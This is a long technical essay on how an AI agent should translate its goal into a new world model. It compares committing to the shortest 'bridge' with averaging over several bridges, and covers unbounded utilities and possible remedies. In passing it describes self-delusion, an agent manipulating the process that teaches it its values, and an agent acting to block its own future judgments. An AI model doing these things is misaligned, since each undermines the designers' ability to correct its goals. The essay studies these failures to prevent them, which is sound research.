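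The choice of rule hardly matters when the bound is small. If the proton bridge has 98.5 per cent of the weight, committing to it loses at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant of the same argument shows when the rules must agree. Suppose a* beats every other action by at least g under φ*. Switching to another action then loses at least p × g under φ* and gains at most 1 − p under the other bridges, so a* also has the highest average whenever p is at least 1/(1 + g). This threshold is two thirds for g = 0.5 and about 0.91 for g = 0.1. In the example g is 0.1 and p is 0.64, so agreement is not guaranteed.

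If the chosen bridge is wrong, the loss can exceed the bound. When B is correct, the agent that committed to A loses 0.8 compared with h, more than twice the bound of 0.36. The bound also grows with the range of utilities. If utilities run from 0 to 1,000, the bound is 1,000 × (1 − p), and if they have no upper limit, there is no bound.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The rules can disagree even without a compromise action. For example, with the same weights on the three bridges, an agent might have only two actions. Action a has a value of 0.6 under A and 0.1 under B, action b has a value of 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B, and both have a value of zero under C. The shortest-bridge rule selects a because it is slightly better under A. Averaging selects b, with an average of 0.608 against 0.416 for a, because b's advantage under B is eight times a's advantage under A, and B has half of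 A's weight.

When two bridges fit equally well but imply different best actions, the mixture selects the longer bridge's action if the stakes under that bridge are more than 2^k times as large, where k is the difference in length in bits. This is because the longer bridge has 1/2^k the weight of the shorter one. The factor is 2 for a 1-bit difference and 1,024 for a 10-bit difference.

The rules can also disagree when the stakes are equal, if several longer bridges favour the same action. For example, four different bridges, one of 10 bits and three of 11, could have the same weights as in the program-counting example, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. If one action succeeds only under the 10-bit bridge and another only under the other three, the shortest-bridge rule again favours the action with the smaller chance of success, 0.4 rather than 0.6. This time the agent cannot remove the disagreement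 by grouping programs, because the three longer bridges are different functions.

If each 11-bit bridge required a different action, none of those actions would have more than a 0.2 chance of success, and both rules would choose the action that suits the 10-bit bridge. Picking the most probable hypothesis is always optimal when only exact identification counts. Suppose each available action names one bridge, and the agent gets 1 for naming the correct one and 0 otherwise. The average utility of naming φ is then w(φ), so both rules choose the bridge with the largest weight.

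Guessing a lock's combination has this structure, since a guess with one wrong digit fails, but goals usually allow partial success. A diamond-maker with a slightly wrong bridge might still produce many diamonds that its designers would accept. An all-or-nothing payoff leaves out the value of an action that does fairly well under several bridges.

### Hibbard's agent and Dewey's agent

The closest published relative of the shortest-bridge rule is an agent that commits to a single world model. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, designed it to prevent self-delusion by defining utility on the states of the model that the agent learns. In self-delusion, an agent manipulates its own observations, much as de Blanc feared it would manipulate a reward signal. The agent's designers do not know the model in advance, so they specify the goal with a description or a picture, for example,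 and an algorithm later matches it to something in the model.

The agent chooses its model with the formula

λ(h) = the program q that maximizes P(h|q) · 2^(−|q|),

where h is the history of its actions and observations and |q| is the length of the program. This is maximum a posteriori selection with a description-length prior. Within the selected model, the agent averages utility over the hidden states that could have produced the history. It does not average over models.

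In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three true-or-false variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The goal is to set a switch to match the hidden one. The readings usually repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two variables have only four combinations, so the agent infers a third, which the specification "the variable that is not observed" identifies. The agent could override its sensors with readings it chooses, but Hibbard proves that it won't, because it would then predict the hidden variable less accurately and score worse.

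Suppose two models remain after training. The leading model has a weight of 0.6 and gives a 60 per cent chance that the hidden variable is true. The other model has a weight of 0.4 and gives a 10 per cent chance. Hibbard's agent ignores the other model and sets the switch to true. Averaged over both models, the chance of true is only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so "false" would be the better setting.

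Hibbard acknowledges that coincidences in the data could lead the agent to a wrong model, but he considers this very unlikely after long training. This is a fair defence for world models, because training will eventually distinguish between models that make different predictions. It does not apply to bridges that fit exactly, because no amount of training can distinguish between them.

He also notes that a specification may match no variable, or several. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He expects designers to write specifications flexible enough to work, and he offers no way to weight several matches, which the agent has when more than one bridge fits. His agent is only an indirect precedent because it commits to one model and assumes that the goal has one translation into that model.

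The mixture rule has a closer precedent. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that start out unsure of their own utility function and learn it from evidence. The designers supply a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes

Σ P(h|a) · Σ P(U|h) · U(h),

where the outer sum runs over possible complete histories h and the inner sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool. If each U in the pool is the translated utility from one bridge, and if the probabilities P(U|h) stay fixed at the posterior weights, this is the mixture rule.

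Dewey's probabilities can change. The online essay *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that must deliver a sandwich to its owner, who may be at home or at work. The drone starts with equal weight on two utility functions, one for each address, and can find out where the owner is at a small loss of utility. If it judged this option by its current weights, finding out would have no benefit, because delivering to either address would still score one half. Dewey's agent instead judges each future by the weights it would have in that future. If finding out loses 0.05, the option is worth 0.95. A drone that had committed to the home address would go straight there without checking.

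For exact-fitting bridges, the evidence in Dewey's formula would have to concern the people who set the goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that an agent learning its goal from such evidence may try to manipulate the process, because it already has values while it is learning new ones. A drone committed to the home address, for example, would have a reason to avoid any message that could send it elsewhere. Armstrong reports a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but adds that this kind of design may be too restrictive.

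That solution favours averaging, but it may fail when an agent can only approximate it. According to the essay on value learners, no real agent can consider every possible history. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead may regard its own future judgments as mistaken and act to prevent them.

### My Favourite Theory

Moral philosophers have debated almost the same choice. A person unsure which moral theory is correct can follow the one she finds most credible, an approach called My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson and Torpman defended a version of it in 2014. Alternatively, she can maximize expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory, and she averages this across theories, weighting each by her credence in it. If bridges replace theories, My Favourite Theory becomes the shortest-bridge rule and maximizing expected choice-worthiness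 becomes the mixture rule.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, support averaging with a case that has a compromise option. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving the whole vial to the human produces 50 units of human welfare, giving it to the chimpanzee produces 100 units of chimpanzee welfare, and splitting it produces 49 units for each. Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count fully or not at all. Splitting the drug therefore has an expected value of 73.5, while each of the other options has 50. If Susan leaned even slightly towards the view that chimpanzees do not count, she would give everything to the human under My Favourite Theory. Compared with splitting the drug, this gains one unit if that view is right and loses 48 if it is wrong.

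A defender of My Favourite Theory can reply that the sum makes sense only if both theories measure value in the same units. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, calls the reliance on such comparisons the main drawback of maximizing expected moral value. Moral theories typically include no rate for converting between their units, and he regards any such rate as arbitrary. This objection is the strongest reason for committing to a single moral theory, but it has much less force against the mixture rule for bridges. Every bridge leads back to the same old model and the same utility function U, so U(φ(s)) is on one scale whichever bridge the agent uses.

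My Favourite Theory can also permit a dominated option, one that is no better than another under any theory and worse under at least one. MacAskill and Ord give a case in which the favourite theory allows two options and a less credible theory forbids one of them. The original rule lets the person choose the forbidden one. Gustafsson and Torpman's version avoids this by using the next most credible theory to break ties. The shortest-bridge rule also needs a tie-breaker, probably more often, because a coarse bridge maps many new states to the same old state and so ranks them equally. The agent could break these ties with the next-shortest bridge.

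A more serious objection is that the advice of My Favourite Theory depends on how theories are counted. In MacAskill and Ord's example, Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and divides her credence equally between them. Each form now has 30 per cent, so the other theory becomes her favourite and she should not kill, even though killing is still right under both forms of utilitarianism.

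A bridge can split in the same way. Suppose A leaves open a detail of the old model that does not affect utility, and filling it in takes one more bit. A then becomes two 11-bit bridges, each with a weight of 0.32, the same weight as B. With two such details, A becomes four bridges with a weight of 0.16 each, and B has the largest weight. The averages under the mixture rule do not change, because the weights of A's pieces still add up to 0.64.

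Gustafsson and Torpman answer the objection by counting two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain she will never face a situation in which they give different prescriptions. The corresponding principle for bridges would group bridges that can never recommend different actions. That puts the pieces of A back together, since the detail that separates them does not affect utility.

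MacAskill and Ord reply that the principle splits theories too finely. They imagine someone with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ slightly in how much extra weight these benefits get, so they have different implications in a few rare cases and count as separate theories. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should then follow utilitarianism even when the action it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions.

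Description lengths can easily give the shortest bridge only a small share of the weight. If one bridge takes 10 bits and 98 others take 11 bits each, the shortest has 2 per cent of the weight and each of the others has 1 per cent. The 98 might differ only in how many flaws a crystal can have and still count as diamond. Each needs extra bits to state its limit, so a cruder bridge with no limit can be the shortest.

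Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that the 98 versions belong together. If so, there is a correct way to count theories, and supporters of My Favourite Theory can use it. The second is that people should choose the option most likely to be right. That principle works like majority voting and can lead to cycles, in which a person makes a series of choices, each following the principle, and ends up worse off than she began. He adds that a bias against theories containing an arbitrary number may be justified, because arbitrariness is a fault in a theory.

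Gustafsson's answer leaves out a third possibility for bridges, the mixture rule. This rule lets the 98 bridges count together without treating them as one bridge, and it cannot produce cycles because it ranks all actions by a single number. Gustafsson sets this approach aside because of the problem of comparing units, which bridges largely avoid. The mixture also accounts for arbitrariness, since every bridge loses weight for each bit needed to specify its number.

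Gustafsson himself rejected My Favourite Theory in 2022, for a reason that does not depend on comparing theories. Suppose a person finds two theories equally credible today, and tomorrow's news will raise her credence in one of them to 60 per cent. If the news favours the first theory, she will choose between a bold option, worth 5 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second, and a safe option, worth 4 according to both. If it favours the second, she will face the same choice with the bold option's values swapped.

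Under My Favourite Theory, she chooses the bold option whichever news she gets. But if the first theory is true, there is only a 60 per cent chance that the news will favour it, so always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe gives 4. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. She can therefore see in advance that following her favourite theory has a lower expected value than playing safe under every theory she takes seriously. Maximizing expected value avoids this because it leads her to choose the safe option after either piece of news. In this example the news affects which choice she will face, but Gustafsson also constructs a longer one in which it doesn't.

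She could avoid this by making a plan today and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore moral evidence that arrives later, and that today's judgment is no more authoritative than tomorrow's.

His argument carries over to bridges when the agent expects to learn more about what its designers meant. Suppose two bridges are equally long and a remark from the designers will soon favour one of them. An agent that always acts on whichever bridge currently ranks first can do worse, by the standards of both bridges, than one that takes a compromise action. If the bridges fit exactly and no such remark will come, the weights never change, so the argument does not apply. The case for averaging then depends on the stakes under each bridge and on whether the weights are genuine degrees of belief.

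## Is a mixture of bridges the same as one probabilistic bridge?

The mixture rule averages the utilities that several bridges produce. A probabilistic bridge also involves an average, because it translates a new state into a distribution over old ones. For many goals the two averages are equal, so an agent that commits to one probabilistic bridge can act exactly like one that keeps the whole mixture. The two averages differ when the goal compares states at different times, or when the agent can learn more about which bridge is right.

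### The averaging identity

Let φᵢ(o|s) be the probability with which bridge i translates new state s into old state o. For a deterministic bridge, it is 1 for one old state and 0 for all the others. The averaged bridge is

φ̄(o|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(o|s),

where wᵢ is the weight of bridge i. Since the weights add up to 1, φ̄ also gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, which makes it a bridge. The average translated utility of s is then

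Σᵢ wᵢ · [Σₒ φᵢ(o|s) · U(o)] = Σₒ [Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(o|s)] · U(o) = Σₒ φ̄(o|s) · U(o).

On the left, the agent translates through every bridge and averages the results, while on the right it translates once, through φ̄. The two sides differ only in the order of addition, so every state, and therefore every action, has the same utility either way.

The same identity appears in research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's reward function from her behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derived a probability distribution over reward functions from such behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts one of their results to prove that the best plan under an uncertain reward function is the best plan for the average reward function. The agent adds up rewards over its whole future, but each reward depends on the state at one moment. A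 goal can therefore extend over time and still obey the identity, provided each moment contributes a separate term. The proof also assumes that the total reward is bounded, which lets it swap the order of two averages even when the sums are infinite.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also shows that the best plan for the average reward has the smallest Bayesian regret, which is the average amount by which a plan falls short of the best plan for the true reward. Even this smallest regret need not be small. In the earlier example, the compromise h has the highest average utility but is not the best action under any of the bridges A, B and C.

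Averaging also preserves exactness in at least one setting. Lang and Forré define a linear ontology translation as a linear map from one set of features to another that turns the first model's description of every possible course of events into the second model's description. If two maps Ψ₁ and Ψ₂ both do this, any weighted average of them does too, because both maps produce the same description for each course of events.

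Conversely, when the models are finite, any probabilistic bridge is a mixture of deterministic ones, since an agent could draw one old state for each new state in advance and keep the list. But different mixtures can produce the same bridge. Suppose a bridge translates each of two new positions into old position 2 or 3 with equal probability. It could be the average of two deterministic bridges that each translate both new positions into the same old position, or of two that each translate them into different ones.

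### The middle of the corridor

In the five-position corridor, suppose bridge L translates the middle position into old position 2, bridge R translates it into old position 3, and the two agree everywhere else. An even mixture of L and R gives an averaged bridge that translates the middle position into each of those old positions with probability 0.5, almost exactly the 0.503 and 0.496 that de Blanc found. If the original goal gave each old position a utility equal to its number, the five new positions would have utilities of 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4.

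De Blanc did not average anything, however. He optimized a single probabilistic map, and his criterion does not treat that map as equivalent to its two parts. If the return map φ⁻¹ keeps the values he found, L and R each have an infinite misfit, while the split has a finite one. The comparison is closer if φ⁻¹ can change as well. For L, the best return map is as follows:

| Old position | Translation back into the new model under L |
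|---|---|
| 1 | 1 with probability ¾, 2 with probability ¼ |
| 2 | 2 or 3 with probability ½ each |
| 3 | 3 with probability ¼, 4 with probability ¾ |
| 4 | 5 |

With this map, the divergences for L total about 10.5 bits, compared with about 9.9 for de Blanc's result. R has the same total because it is L's mirror image.

So the split fits better, but only by about 0.56 bits. Suppose the split takes 2 more bits to describe than L or R, because a program has to state the probabilities. If we use de Blanc's total as the misfit D, the split has the smallest K + nD only when n is above about 3.6. For smaller n, the shortest-bridge rule selects L or R, with a tie-breaker to choose between them. A mixture of just L and R gives each a weight of one half at every n.

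That balance depends on an exact tie. If L's misfit were 0.1 bits smaller than R's, L would outweigh R by 1,024 to 1 at n = 100, and the averaged bridge would translate the middle into old position 2 almost every time. A single probabilistic bridge that split the middle would keep the same probabilities at any n.

*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) explains this difference for classifiers. Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data. It spreads weight over several hypotheses only because it is still uncertain which one that is, and with more data the weight concentrates on the most probable one. In Minka's example, a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of three circles. An equal vote among the circles is always right, but Bayesian averaging moves towards a single circle and becomes less accurate as data accumulate.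 Minka's remedy is to average over a larger set of hypotheses that includes combinations of the original ones. For bridges, this would mean averaging over probabilistic bridges as well as deterministic ones.

### Smoothing a staircase

Thomas Colthurst objected in 2013 that U(φ(s)) is probably not the utility function an agent really wants. His example was the line of ten positions, 0 to 9, that turns out to have a hundred, 0 to 99. The utility of each old position is its number, and the bridge is floor(x/10), which divides by ten and rounds down. The translated utility therefore rises in steps, staying at 3 from position 30 to 39 and jumping to 4 at 40. Colthurst wanted something smoother, such as x/10.

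A mixture of staircases can provide it. Take the ten bridges

φₖ(x) = floor((x + k)/10), for k = 0, 1, …, 9,

with any result above 9 reduced to 9, and give each a weight of 0.1. Write x as 10q + r, where r is its last digit. The bridge φₖ gives q + 1 if r + k is at least 10, and q otherwise. Exactly r of the ten values of k meet that condition, so the average is q + r/10 = x/10. At x = 37, three bridges give 3 and seven give 4, for an average of 3.7.

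This works for x up to 90. Beyond that, utility is capped at 9, so every position from 90 to 99 has a utility of 9, as it did under the original bridge. An agent that wants to reach the far end now has a reason to take every step up to position 90, but still has none to go further.

Wider steps solve this problem. If k runs from 0 to 10 and the bridges are floor((x + k)/11), no result exceeds 9, and by the same argument their average is exactly x/11. The utility then rises steadily from 0 at one end to 9 at the other. By the identity, one probabilistic bridge gives the same result. For example, it translates position 37 into old position 3 with probability 7/11 and old position 4 with probability 4/11.

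Equal weights are a strong assumption, though. A program for floor(x/10) does not have to specify a shift, so a 2^(−K) prior favours it. If each of the other nine bridges takes 4 more bits and all ten fit equally well, the unshifted bridge has a weight of 0.64 and the others have 0.04 each. The average is then q + 0.04r, which rises slowly within each block and jumps at the end of it:

| New position | Unshifted bridge alone | Ten bridges, equal weights | Ten bridges, 2^(−K) weights |
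|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.00 |
| 37 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.28 |
| 39 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.36 |
| 40 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The bridges might not fit equally well either. With k = 9, only one new position translates into old position 0, while nineteen translate into old position 9.

Colthurst's own proposal was to put a prior on utility functions instead of bridges. The agent would choose the most probable function whose average over the new positions in each block equals the original utility of the corresponding old position. He suggested that the prior should favour functions that are smooth, symmetric and simple to compute, but he offered no general way to construct it. (The function x/10 does not quite meet his condition, because it averages 3.45 over positions 30 to 39. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere corrects this without changing any choice.)

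His proposal allows functions that no mixture of bridges can produce. The corrected straight line reaches 9.45 at position 99, although no old position had a utility above 9. A translated utility is always an average of old utilities, so it cannot leave their range. This restriction is a safeguard if the designers meant the old maximum as a limit, but a handicap if they wanted the agent to go as far as possible.

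A commenter replied to Colthurst that de Blanc's map is already probabilistic, so the translated utility can change smoothly. That is correct, but it shows only that a smooth translation is possible. De Blanc's criterion scores a bridge by its predictions and doesn't use the utility function, so any smoothness is a by-product of predictive fit.

### Goals that compare two moments

The identity requires a utility that depends on one old state at a time. Suppose instead that the agent gets 1 if it is in the same old position at two successive times and 0 otherwise, and that it stays in the middle of the new corridor. It is in old position 2 both times under L and in old position 3 both times under R, so it earns 1 in either case. The mixture therefore gives staying put a utility of 1.

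The averaged bridge, applied separately at each time, translates the two moments into old positions 2 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 2, or 3 and 3, with probability ¼ each. The positions match in half of these cases, so staying put has a utility of 0.5. If another action has a utility of 0.7 under both bridges, an agent using the mixture stays put, while an agent using the averaged bridge takes the other action.

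The gap widens over longer periods. If the agent must be in the same old position at ten successive times, the mixture still gives 1 and the averaged bridge gives 1/512. The averaged bridge can also overestimate how well the agent does. If the goal rewards each change of old position, an agent that stands still for ten time steps gets nothing under L or R, but under the averaged bridge it gets credit for 4.5 changes on average.

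A similar problem arises when an agent translates a large object piece by piece. In the diamond example, the proton bridge has 64 times the weight of the narrower bridge, so a crystal of carbon-14 has a 64/65 chance of being diamond. If the agent applied that probability independently to each of a thousand atoms, and required all of them to be carbon, the crystal's chance of being diamond would fall below one in a million.

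Game theorists draw the same distinction between choosing a whole plan at random, called a mixed strategy, and randomizing at each decision, called a behaviour strategy. Their standard example is an absent-minded driver who must pass one motorway exit and take the next, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. He cannot get home if he tosses a coin once, before leaving, to decide between always exiting and never exiting, but he has a one in four chance if he tosses it at each exit. The averaged bridge resembles tossing the coin at each exit, because it can produce sequences of old positions that neither L nor R would produce.

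The agent can restore the identity by translating whole histories instead of single states. It averages L's history, "2 then 2", with R's history, "3 then 3", and the probability of a match is 1 again. The single probabilistic bridge's translation of the second moment then depends on how it translated the first, so the bridge is no longer just a table with one distribution for each new state.

### What the average leaves out

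Averaging bridges into one also discards information about which of them might be right. Suppose a remark from the designers raises the weight of L from 0.5 to 0.9. Under the mixture rule, the middle position then translates into old position 2 with probability 0.9. An agent that kept only the averaged table can't make this update, because it has no separate bridges to reweight. It can't tell whether 0.5 meant that it was unsure of the translation or that the middle position was halfway between two old ones.

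The loss affects planning as well as updating. The drone in *Value learners & wireheading* should check where its owner is because it expects its weights to change when it finds out. Since those weights depend on what it observes, no table fixed in advance can assign the right value to checking.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both the average and the full distribution. The learner plans for the average reward under its current beliefs, but its target is a plan that comes within ε of the best possible return with probability at least 1 − δ. We cannot tell from the average alone whether a plan meets this target. An action worth 0.5 under both L and R has the same average as an action worth 1 under L and 0 under R, but only the second risks getting nothing.

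### What does committing to one bridge mean?

If all the candidate bridges are deterministic, an agent that commits to one bridge translates each new state in only one way. It can then choose a different action from the mixture rule even on single-state goals, as when it rejects the compromise action h.

If probabilistic bridges are allowed, the shortest one may be an average. "Average all eleven shifts" could be a shorter instruction than one that names a particular shift, since it doesn't need to include a number. An agent using the shortest-bridge rule would then act on a smooth utility function, just as it would if it averaged the eleven bridges with equal weights. But it would have committed to a fixed table of probabilities. It would be treating uncertainty about the translation as a property of the states, so learning more about what its designers meant could not change the table unless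 the agent reconsidered its choice of bridge.

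## Can a bridge with very little weight control the decision?

The mixture rule averages each action's utility over all bridges, including deviant ones, which fit the predictions but translate the goal in a way its designers would reject. Deviant bridges with little total weight can do little harm if utilities have fixed limits, but if utilities have no upper limit, even one bridge with very little weight can determine the choice.

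### The loss when utilities are bounded

Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the deviant bridges have a total weight of e. Let R(a) be the average utility of action a over the other bridges, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1, and let X(a) be the same kind of average over the deviant ones. Under the mixture rule, the agent maximizes

(1 − e) · R(a) + e · X(a).

Let m be the action this selects, and let r be the action with the highest R. Since m scores at least as high as r,

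(1 − e) · R(m) + e · X(m) ≥ (1 − e) · R(r) + e · X(r).

Rearranging gives

R(r) − R(m) ≤ e/(1 − e) · [X(m) − X(r)] ≤ e/(1 − e),

because the difference in brackets cannot exceed 1. Measured by the other bridges, then, the deviant ones cost at most e/(1 − e). In the example with bridges A, B and C, C has a weight of 0.04. If C is deviant, it can cost at most 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042. A single deviant bridge that is 10 bits longer than the shortest can cost less than 0.001.

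The limit applies to the average loss over the other bridges, so the loss under a single one can be larger. The limit grows with the range of utilities, as does the bound on the loss from committing to one bridge.

### Small weight, large stakes

Without the upper limit, the agent could have a fourth action, c, with a utility of V if C is correct and 0 if A or B is. Its average utility is 0.04V. The compromise action h averages 0.832, so the agent chooses c if V exceeds 20.8, even though its own weights imply a 96 per cent chance that c will achieve nothing.

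This is the earlier trade between length and stakes, in which a bridge that is k bits longer needs stakes about 2^k times as large to offset its lower weight. With a goal that counts objects, the stakes can easily be large enough to offset ten extra bits. The agent only needs to be able to make 1,024 times as many diamonds by a deviant bridge's standard as by the intended one. A factor of a million would offset about 20 bits.

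Much larger factors are possible, because a short program can output an enormous number. Suppose the old model includes a distant region that never affects the agent's observations, and doesn't specify what that region contains. A bridge could translate every new state in which the agent has raised a certain flag into an old state in which the region contains 2^j diamonds. If fit depends only on predicted observations, this bridge fits exactly for every j.

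Suppose the instruction about the flag takes 20 bits. One standard prefix-free code for whole numbers needs 13 bits for j = 100, so the bridge for j = 100 is 33 bits longer than the shortest. Its weight is 2^33 times smaller, but its payoff is 2^100 diamonds, so it adds 2^67 diamonds times the weight of the shortest bridge to the average for raising the flag. For j = 200 the code needs only two more bits, and the bridge adds 2^165 diamonds times the same weight. Since the terms keep growing, the average utility of raising the flag is infinite. Other bridges put the diamonds there when the flag stays down, so the average for that action is infinite too, and the mixture rule can no longer rank the two.

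### De Blanc's convergence theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this kind of failure is general. His agent faces an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. It knows the outputs for finitely many inputs, and it must evaluate a new input by the utility of the output it expects. He made three assumptions:

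- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the known outputs.
- The prior probability of each such function is at least some positive number that a program can calculate from the function's place in a numbered list. (The prior itself need not be computable.)
- The utility of an output is at least as large, in absolute value, as some computable function that has no upper limit.

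Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of an untested input never converges.

The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Among the first x programs in the list, one produces the largest output on the new input, and this output is the record. As x increases, the record exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. From each record-setting program, de Blanc built a hypothesis that reproduces the known outputs and gives every other input an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the record. The lower limit on the prior shrinks only at a computable rate, so for infinitely many of these hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge. Bounded utilities always give a finite sum, so for computable utility functions,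 expected utility converges if and only if utility is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result from single inputs to policies, which specify an action for every possible history. The agent acts and perceives in endless cycles and gives some probability to every computable environment. Its utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. For any chosen limit, a program can confirm from the beginning of some sequences that their utility exceeds that limit. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, expected utility is always undefined.

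De Blanc thought that perhaps his most questionable assumption was that utility depends on perceptions. He compared it to supposing that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and friends but not about the people themselves. He said the theorem does not apply to other kinds of utility function, though it might generalize to some. A goal translated through a bridge is one of those other kinds, because it depends on states.

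The earlier theorem is closer to the bridge problem, although de Blanc did not apply it to bridges. If we number the states of both models, a bridge is a function from new numbers to old ones. The known outputs are the translations already settled, and utility depends on the old state. If all his assumptions held, the mixture rule would give no finite translated utility to any new state whose translation is not settled.

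For bridges, however, the first two assumptions are much harder to satisfy. The hypotheses in his proof map every unfamiliar input to the same output, and a bridge that did this would usually have a large or infinite misfit. The result carries over only if misfit lowers the weights of enough extravagant bridges by no more than a fixed factor. The flag bridges meet this condition because they alter only a detail that no observation tests. The theorem also needs infinitely many old states, since a finite list of utilities always has a largest member, so it does not apply to de Blanc's corridor, which has only finitely many.

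An agent that uses only the shortest bridge doesn't sum over bridges, so it cannot have this problem. Its expected utility can still diverge if the new model itself assigns small probabilities to enormous payoffs, but an agent that averages over bridges would have the same problem.

Even if nearly all the weight moves to good bridges, an unbounded utility function can remain dangerous. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a parallel case in which a population of competing programs converges on the highest possible fitness. A small remaining chance of one catastrophic program could still drive expected utility towards minus infinity. The paper proves that expected utility converges if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

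### Many light bridges

The limit e/(1 − e) depends on the total weight of the deviant bridges, which can be large even when each bridge has very little. If 2^k bridges are each k bits longer than the shortest, their combined weight equals that of the shortest. With 1,024 deviant bridges that are each 10 bits longer, and no other rivals, e is one half, so the limit is 1 and gives no protection.

It is easy to construct a family of bridges that each have very little weight but together have much more. Each bridge can be the shortest one with an added instruction, "except that new state number j counts as the best old state". If the new model has 1,024 states, specifying j takes 10 bits. Suppose the rest of the instruction takes 5 bits and the exception adds almost no misfit, because state j is rare. Each of these bridges then has 1/32,768 of the shortest bridge's weight, but all 1,024 together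 have 1/32 of it. In a model with about a million states, each exception would take 10 more bits, but there would be 1,024 times as many exceptions, so the total would still be 1/32.

The family's effect also depends on whether its members favour the same action. If the agent can reach only one state, each exception favours a different destination, and none gains more than 1/32,768 of the shortest bridge's weight. But if one action takes the agent through every state, and a single visit is enough for full utility, all 1,024 exceptions favour that action.

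### Bounding the utility function

De Blanc suggested a bounded utility function as perhaps the simplest remedy. He also suggested an uncomputable utility function, though this is little more than a curiosity. For example, if utility equals the description length of everything the agent perceives, it has no upper limit but its expected value is finite.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward. They prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, which means that two histories have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. Because their agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function over infinite histories must also be bounded.

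The objection to a bound is that it changes the goal. A diamond-maker could replace the number of diamonds, N, with the utility N/(N + 1,000), which stays below 1. A million diamonds then have a utility of about 0.999, and two million have only 0.0005 more. The guarantee from the start of the section limits the loss of utility, but in this flat part of the curve a small loss of utility can mean a large loss of diamonds. With e = 0.04, the agent may give up nearly 0.042 of utility for the sake of a deviant bridge. That would lower its utility from 0.999 to 0.957, and the number of diamonds from a million to about 22,000.

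A constant larger than 1,000 would move the flat part further out, but it would also let larger deviant payoffs count almost in full. So the designers must guess how many diamonds the agent will be able to make.

### Dropping bridges below a threshold

The agent could instead ignore every bridge whose weight is below some threshold t. At most 1/t bridges remain, so the sum over them is finite if each one gives a finite expected utility. Setting t to zero gives the mixture rule, and setting it so high that only the heaviest bridge meets it gives the shortest-bridge rule.

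Even with a threshold of t = 0.05, a bridge just above it can control the choice if its stakes are about 20 times as large as the others'. A tiny change in a bridge's estimated length can also move it across the threshold and remove all of its influence.

A threshold is also as sensitive as the shortest-bridge rule to how bridges are counted. If four irrelevant details split A into 16 bridges with a weight of 0.04 each, a threshold of 0.05 removes every version of A, along with C, and B alone controls the decision. Grouping bridges that never differ in utility fixes this case, but it does not help with 1,024 bridges whose utilities differ slightly.

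A bridge's weight also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of a reference machine, which fixes the language, as a long-standing open problem with no answer in sight. If a new language lengthens one bridge by 5 bits relative to another, it divides that bridge's relative weight by 32, enough to move many bridges across a threshold.

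### Rescaling each translated utility

A third remedy makes the stakes equal under every bridge. For each bridge, the agent rescales utilities so that the best available action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the example, action c then scores 1 under C however large V is, so its average stays at 0.04 and the agent chooses h.

Rescaling also removes differences in stakes that the agent ought to consider. Suppose A has a weight of two thirds and B has one third. Action x makes 1,001 diamonds if A is correct and none if B is, while action y makes 1,000 either way. The plain averages are about 667 for x and 1,000 for y. After rescaling, x scores 1 under A and 0 under B, while y scores 0 under A and 1 under B. The agent therefore chooses x, risking 1,000 diamonds to gain one.

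Its choice also depends on options it would never take. If the agent gains a third action that makes no diamonds under either bridge, the worst outcome under A drops from 1,000 to 0, so y scores 0.999 under A and still scores 1 under B. The agent then switches from x to y.

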